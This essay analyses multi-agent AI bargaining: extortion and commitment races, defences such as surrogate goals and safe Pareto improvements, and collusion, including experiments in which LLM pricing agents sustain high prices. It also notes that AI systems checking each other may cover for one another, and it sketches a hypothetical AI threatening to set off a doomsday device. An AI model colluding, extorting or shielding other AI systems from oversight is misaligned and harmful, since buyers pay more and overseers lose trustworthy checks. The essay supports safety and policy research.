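| The attacker commits first and the target sees it | 3 | −3 |
| The target commits first and the attacker sees it | 0 | 0 |
| Both commit before seeing the other's commitment | −2 | −10 |

The demand, the harm and the cost of inflicting it are the same in every row. The result depends on who commits first and who can see the commitment. In the last row, the deposit doesn't protect the target because the attacker didn't see it in time.

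The attacker's proof doesn't have to be conclusive. If the threatened harm is 10 and the demand is 3, the target should pay if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the attacker will carry out the threat. If the harm were 100, a chance of just over 3% would be enough. Keeping verification tools away from extortionists therefore offers little protection against the worst threats.

### The race to commit first

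Each side in this example wants to commit before the other. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, however it came about. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

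An agent counts as committing second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. An agent that carefully reads its counterpart's code may therefore lose to one that committed without reading the other's code. This gives both agents a reason to commit early, before they have thought much about the consequences.

Even agents that mean to be fair can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they must divide $100 worth of computing time, and A could use all of it but B could use only $50 worth. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the highest product of the two gains, which is $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has committed to the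 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67, and each punishes the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. People rarely make devastating threats today, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might differ, because an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by not simulating its counterpart until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

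Slow verification makes the race more dangerous. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's.

Two AIs could each promise to back down if they discover that their demands clash. But if one AI will back down, the other has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to make a demand it can't withdraw. A compulsory waiting period before any commitment becomes binding might help, though it could start a new race to confirm first.

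### Threats in smart contracts

Agents can already make visible commitments through smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Anyone can read a smart contract, and the blockchain runs it exactly as written. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, show how a bidder could use one to manipulate an auction. (The economist Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm commits before the others.)

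In one of their examples, three bidders compete for two identical items. Scaled up to dollars, each item is worth $25 to bidder 1, $50 to bidder 2 and $75 to bidder 3, and everyone knows this. Winners pay what they bid. Normally, bidders 2 and 3 each bid just over $25, which bidder 1 won't match, so both win.

Suppose bidder 1 is the first to publish a contract, which commits it to bid two cents if the others commit to bidding one cent each, and just over $50 otherwise. Carrying out this threat would mean paying $50 for something worth $25. But if the others defied the threat, bidder 2 would get nothing and bidder 3 would have to pay more than $50, for a gain of only $25. They do better to comply and draw lots for the second item.

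Bidder 3 could also go first. It offers the others the same deal but threatens only to bid as usual, and they accept because neither would do better in the normal auction. Ignoring the cents, the average gains are:

| Who commits first | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Bidder 1 | $25 | $25 | $37.50 | $0 |
| Bidder 3 | $12.50 | $25 | $75 | $0 |

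Bidder 1 couldn't profitably win an item in the normal auction, but by going first it gets one almost free, which leaves bidder 3 and the seller worse off. The total gain also falls from $125 to $87.50 if bidder 1 goes first, or to $112.50 if bidder 3 does, because the items no longer always go to the bidders who value them most.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that similar attacks can work in larger auctions, including the one the Ethereum blockchain uses to decide which transactions to process. For an attack to work, the bidders' valuations must be fairly close together, and there must not be too many bidders for each item. In a large auction with valuations spread evenly over a range, an attack is almost certain to be possible when bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. The leader can also win over a few bidders with high valuations by promising them free items.

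These mathematical results assume that bidders know one another's valuations, don't mind risk and can all use contracts. Risk-averse bidders would find the lottery less attractive, which would make the attack harder. But any AI agent with internet access can use smart contracts, and Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that understanding such attacks may help to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

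### Refusing to pay

An obvious defence is to refuse all threats. An agent known to do this should rarely suffer for it, but the policy deters only attackers that learn of it before they commit to a threat. If the attacker committed earlier, or deliberately committed without checking the agent's policy, the agent loses 10 by refusing when it could have lost 3 by giving in.

Whether refusal deters threats therefore depends on what attackers can see. Suppose a share *r* of targets refuse and an attacker can't tell which. In the earlier example, a binding threat brings the attacker 3(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 3 − 5*r* on average, so it keeps threatening until more than 60% of targets refuse. At 50%, it still gains 0.5 per threat, and every refuser it threatens loses 10. At 70%, it stops, which also protects the targets that would have paid. If attackers could identify the refusers, they would threaten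 only the others, so verification would protect only the targets that can bind themselves.

A target could also refuse most of the time. If it pays 39% of the time, the attacker loses 0.05 per threat on average and has no reason to make one. If an attacker threatens it anyway, the target loses about 7.3 on average instead of 10.

Agents that refuse threats also need to tell them apart from ordinary bargaining. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless it gets a higher price may be bluffing, or it may really do better by selling elsewhere. Only the supplier knows its costs, so the buyer may not be able to tell which is true. An agent that treats every tough offer as extortion will lose deals it should have accepted.

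### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

Another defence redirects threats instead of refusing them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from a local market. To prevent this, Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal for others to threaten instead of what he cares about. The agent now cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the adverts. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

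In the earlier example, the attacker would threaten to burn 2 instead of doing harm of 10. If the target paid, the attacker would still get 3 and the target lose 3. If the target refused, the attacker would still lose 2, but the target would lose nothing. If one encounter in ten used to end in harm, the target would save 1 per encounter on average, and the attacker would be no worse off. To give the attacker a reason to switch, the target can slightly reduce what the attacker loses by threatening the surrogate.

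Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. A model passed if it gave in to both equally often. Simply describing the goal in the model's instructions worked worst. Two other methods did far better, and about equally well. One was further training, and the other used three separate steps:

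1. The model decides whether the message threatens to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten threat without knowing that anyone rewrote it.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. But even before the change, strong models in many cases gave in to pointless threats (such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to give in to pointless threats. Current models may not have this weakness. The experiments also do not establish whether an attacker would believe that an agent had such a goal.

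This is a serious limitation, because a surrogate goal works only if the attacker can verify it. If Alice suspects that the agent doesn't care about burned money, she will threaten the adverts. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests using a zero-knowledge proof to show that an agent has the goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. Such a proof would be hard to construct for a neural network.

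Bob also has an incentive to undermine the arrangement, because once refusal does him no harm, he would like his agent to refuse every time. Alice would then burn money and gain nothing, so she would go back to threatening the adverts. For the arrangement to work, she has to be confident that the agent bargains no harder than it would have done without the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. The first compares the agent's demands with those it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. The second compares them with those it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Researchers haven't settled which is necessary.

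### Making failed bargaining less costly

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the parties to agree on a fair deal or predict how bargaining would have ended. In a simple version, two countries disputing a territory hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as it would have had of winning a war.

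Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that surrogate goals require others to see deep into an agent's decision-making. They look for improvements that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim the disputed part with an announcement or with its navy. The payoffs are:

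| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect to get 5, so they can't agree on an outcome in advance. Instead, each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have already agreed to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of choices. With one number changed so that all the payoffs follow the same rule, the lotteries are worth:

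| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **A writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The countries therefore face the same strategic choice as before and should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Neither is worse off in any outcome, and war is less likely. For example, if both write "navy", a coin toss determines whether the result is war or two peaceful announcements. Others can check that the countries obey the lottery, but the countries must be willing to fight if the toss comes out that way.

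Such improvements aren't always available, and when several are, the parties must choose between them. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested different versions on many random games. Improvements were much more common if the players could also pay each other, but payments made it harder to agree on which one to use, because the players could haggle over the gains.

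### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that read each other's code could look for an improvement after their demands have clashed. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a renegotiation program that works like this:

1. It contains a default program, which makes the player's usual demands.
2. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it follows the default.
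3. If the other program does, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
4. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. A insists on a 50% share, while B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both renegotiate, their demands stay the same, but when these clash, each attempts a takeover and B does not set off the device.

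DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player will want to use a program that guarantees both players at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the extortion example, that payoff is −3 for the target, from paying, and 0 for the attacker, from making no threat. So if the attacker has bound itself to do harm and the target has bound itself to refuse, their programs could have the target destroy 3 of its own money and the attacker do nothing. Both do better than if the attacker carried out the threat, which would leave the attacker with −2 and the target with −10, and the target gains nothing by refusing instead of paying.

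But the attacker now loses nothing when a threat fails, so any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, whereas before the target had to pay at least 40% of the time. A target should therefore agree to renegotiate only if this won't lead to threats that the attacker wouldn't otherwise have made. Surrogate goals largely avoid this problem because the attacker still loses about as much from a failed threat as before.

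The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that players choose them independently, so it doesn't cover a commitment race. It also assumes that players expect nobody to treat a program more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without independent choices, but says that this needs checking. The agenda also notes that the published program offers its fallback too freely, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining aggressively.

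An agent may also refuse to renegotiate because it wants to look tough. To rule out exploitation, its counterpart would have to verify both what its program does and what it would have done against a different program. This is feasible for a short script but probably not for a neural network.

### Devices that need everyone's consent

The extortion example supports Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that multilateral commitments favour cooperation. The target would never sign an agreement to pay 3 or suffer 10. So if the attacker had no other way to bind itself, the target would not believe the threat, and both sides would get 0.

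The protection is weaker if an agent can also make binding commitments on its own. In the auction, bidder 3 agrees to join the lottery, which costs it $12.50 on average, because bidder 1 has committed to something worse for bidder 3 if it refuses. Agreements that every party accepts can therefore be very unequal, as with programs that read each other's code. The seller loses the most and has no chance to consent.

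Banning one-sided commitments would also remove some defences against extortion, such as surrogate goals and deposits that a target forfeits if it pays. If a trading platform allowed only multilateral contracts, an attacker could still publish a threat in a smart contract elsewhere, and a target limited to the platform's tools would have no way to commit to refusing. A multilateral device therefore protects best where one operator controls every way agents can bind themselves, which is unlikely on the open internet.

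A platform could instead allow one-sided commitments to pay, deliver or refuse, but not those that trigger harm. This rule would stop an agent from binding itself to leak secrets, but other threats are harder to recognise, such as bidder 1's, which was only to bid $50 in an auction.

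## Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Verification can do harm even when every agent that uses it gains and nobody makes a threat, because the agents may be cooperating against someone else. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or works against the purpose the agents' owners gave them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* calls it "undesired cooperation". The standard example is sellers agreeing to keep prices high.

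### Price-fixing as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same product. Each unit costs them $10, and each shop can charge $14 or $16. At $14, 100 people a day buy it. Ten of them value it at $15 and the rest at more than $16, so only 90 buy if both shops charge $16. Buyers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each cell shows A's daily profit, then B's.

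| | B charges $16 | B charges $14 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $16** | $270, $270 | $0, $400 |
| **A charges $14** | $400, $0 | $200, $200 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging $16. On its own, each shop charges $14 and makes $200 a day, but any tool that solves the dilemma lets both charge $16 and make $270 each. Buyers then lose $190 a day, because 90 of them pay $2 more and the other ten lose the $1 each would have gained by buying. The shops together gain $140, so total welfare falls by $50.

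Gal's *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, a 2017 note for the OECD, lists three conditions that the economist George Stigler identified for such an arrangement. The sellers must reach an understanding, detect cheating and be able to threaten cheats credibly. (It must also be hard for new sellers to enter the market.) Verified conditional commitments could help with all three. They may even be more useful to price-fixers than to honest traders, who can already ask a court to enforce a contract. Requiring every party's consent offers some protection against extortion, but it doesn't help here because the shops gladly consent and the buyers aren't parties to the agreement.

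### Pricing algorithms that rivals can decode

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo 2016, first circulated in 2015) uses a model to show how transparency could produce high prices without any agreement. Two firms set prices through algorithms that respond to past prices. Each firm can revise its algorithm only at random times. When it gets the chance, it has already decoded its rival's current algorithm and can choose its own in response. Customers arrive often, and revisions are rare.

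Salcedo proves that under these conditions, in every equilibrium, the firms' joint profits are very likely to stay close to those of a monopolist once each firm has had at least one chance to revise.

One of Salcedo's examples uses an algorithm that copies the rival's last price. With the two shops, it could work like this:

1. Both shops charge $14. A gets a chance to revise and installs a program that copies B's price from the day before. A still charges $14, so it loses nothing.
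2. B gets its chance and decodes A's program. If B raises its price to $16, it sells nothing for a day and loses $200. A then follows, and B makes $70 a day more than before. This is worthwhile if A's program stays in place for at least three more days.
3. B could now undercut A and make an extra $130 for one day. But A would copy the lower price, and B would lose $70 a day from then on. B therefore keeps charging $16.

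B has reason to risk the first day's loss only if it knows how A's program will respond and expects the program to stay in place. The general proof uses a harsher algorithm, which drops its price to zero if the rival stops cooperating.

A serious weakness of Salcedo's theorem is its assumption that revisions are rare. The theorem covers the limit in which firms give almost no weight to what happens after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk note in their *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026) that at an interest rate of 5% a year, even firms that revised once every 20 years would give the period after the next revision half of the total weight, and firms that revised five times a year would give it 99%.

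Lamba and Zhuk's own model, in the 2022 version of *Pricing with algorithms*, lets firms revise their algorithms frequently and assumes that a firm choosing an algorithm considers only its rival's current one. Both firms then make at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually makes at least about half a monopolist's profit. If firms can also respond to algorithms their rivals used earlier, many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices, but Lamba and Zhuk find the strategies behind some of these outcomes too complicated to be realistic. The models give good reason to expect that readable algorithms make monopoly prices easier to sustain, though such prices are not inevitable.

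A firm may be able to learn a rival's pricing algorithm without seeing its code. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, an algorithm responds only to its rival's current price, so the rival can learn the whole algorithm by trying each possible price once. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon did something similar, using an algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match and then raising those prices. Amazon rejects this, and the case is still open, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Gal notes that neural networks are much harder to decode.

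### High prices without access to code

Much of the evidence on pricing comes from algorithms that can see rivals' prices but not their code. Keeping prices high by responding to rivals' prices, without any agreement, is tacit collusion, which is legal in most countries according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that in German petrol markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted them.

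Language models can do the same. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents reached high prices without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted worries about price wars into the agents' reasoning, prices rose further. Small changes to the agents' instructions also had a large effect.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. The models saw one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each type of market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In the results below, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

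| Sellers | Average profit in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers' low profits were no help to buyers, because their prices had drifted above even the monopoly level and driven customers away.

Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Harrington (2018) reserves the word for strategies that reward sellers for keeping prices high and punish those that don't. In Lee's markets, once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Some of these high prices may therefore have lasted without much threat of punishment, though buyers still paid them.

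*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of transparency, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with equal access to data kept prices 22% above the competitive level. When one had less access to its rival's past prices, the gap fell to 7%. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. If agents could read each other's code, buyers could lose the protection that a larger number of sellers gives them, because Tennenholtz's matching programs can sustain an agreement among any number of players.

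Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how they are deployed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a price every round from a full history that included rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing only occasionally, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the contrast can't be attributed solely to whether agents saw rivals' prices.

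Hiding information doesn't always keep prices low. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that don't communicate and don't care about future profits, so threats of punishment can't work. Their learning algorithms could still push prices up to collusive levels. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a strategy that never reacts to a rival's behaviour. A seller using it mostly charges high prices, which leads a learning rival to raise its own, and profits by occasionally undercutting the rival.

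More information can even lower prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) found that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition between businesses with limited capacity, because they then compete under actual conditions each time rather than average ones.

The case that reading code itself leads to collusion rests mainly on theory and small games. The agents that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested read one another's programs, but their games had no buyers whom collusion could harm. Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that cooperation appears above certain thresholds of transparency, and they treat that cooperation as a model of collusion. The same reasoning also applies to oversight that relies on AI systems checking each other, since the systems may do better by covering for one another.

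### Transparency to regulators but not to rivals

One reply is to let regulators, but not rivals, read pricing algorithms. Gal explains that when rivals can see how a firm makes decisions, they can more easily predict its reactions, find the most profitable joint price and work out how to punish cheating. A regulator could use the same access to test how the algorithm responds when a rival cuts its price.

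The regulator would have to test more than the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues warn against auditing only an agent's instructions and underlying model, because deployment choices also affect prices. Lee's mixed markets show that prices also depend on an agent's rivals, so a regulator might need to run several firms' systems together. A cryptographic proof that an algorithm ignores rivals' prices would not be enough either, since strategies that never react to rivals can also raise prices.

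Even if the regulator found a problem, it might struggle to act on it. Harrington argues that US antitrust law doesn't forbid collusion by software that chooses its pricing rules without human intervention, and has proposed ways to change this. Assigning blame would also be difficult. In Lee's mixed markets, for example, Gemini tended to hold prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek made more money by charging slightly less.

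A regulator can't hide prices from rivals without also hiding them from buyers, who need to see them, but it could limit how quickly algorithms respond. If A took three days to copy a price cut, B's extra profit from undercutting it would rise from $130 to $390. The shops would then find it harder to keep prices at $16, and buyers would have time to notice the cheaper shop. But prices would also adjust more slowly to changes in costs.

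Another response is to limit what agents may learn about one another. The US Department of Justice took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, by targeting information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the theory behind the case. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work on restricted communication between agents and on detecting hidden messages. Such limits could block useful cooperation, and the findings on occupancy data suggest that they would raise prices in some markets.

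Funders and platforms could also judge a verification tool by who can use it. A platform might offer binding conditional commitments between buyers and sellers, but not between sellers of the same product. This rule would stop the two shops, but it would also stop some agreements that benefit outsiders. For example, if two AI developers verify each other's promise to delay a risky model, they are rivals agreeing to compete less. They could use the same tool to fix the price of their models. Someone who represents the outsiders therefore has to look at what the rivals are agreeing to, as well as who they are.

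### Whether wider gains outweigh the harm

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that widely shared gains in cooperative skill do good on balance. One of their reasons is that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that these benefits will often outweigh. They leave open when the benefits outweigh the harm.

It isn't true of the two shops, whose extra profit comes entirely from buyers, while the ten lost sales benefit nobody. But a general-purpose tool would have other uses. If it also enabled one used-car sale worth $2,000 to the buyer and seller together, that sale would offset 40 days of price-fixing. The hypothesis could be right about total welfare even if price-fixing became common, though the people who gained might not be the ones who lost.

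The condition that gains be widely shared is harder to meet. Price-fixing brings each shop $70 a day and costs the average buyer $1.90, so each shop has far more reason than any one buyer does to pay for the tool and learn to use it. Without outside support, the shops are likely to get it first.

Cheap AI agents might help buyers catch up. All 100 buyers' agents could commit to buying only at $14, and either shop would then do better selling at that price than selling nothing. But this could start a commitment race, and if the shops committed to selling only at $16 at the same time, nobody would trade.
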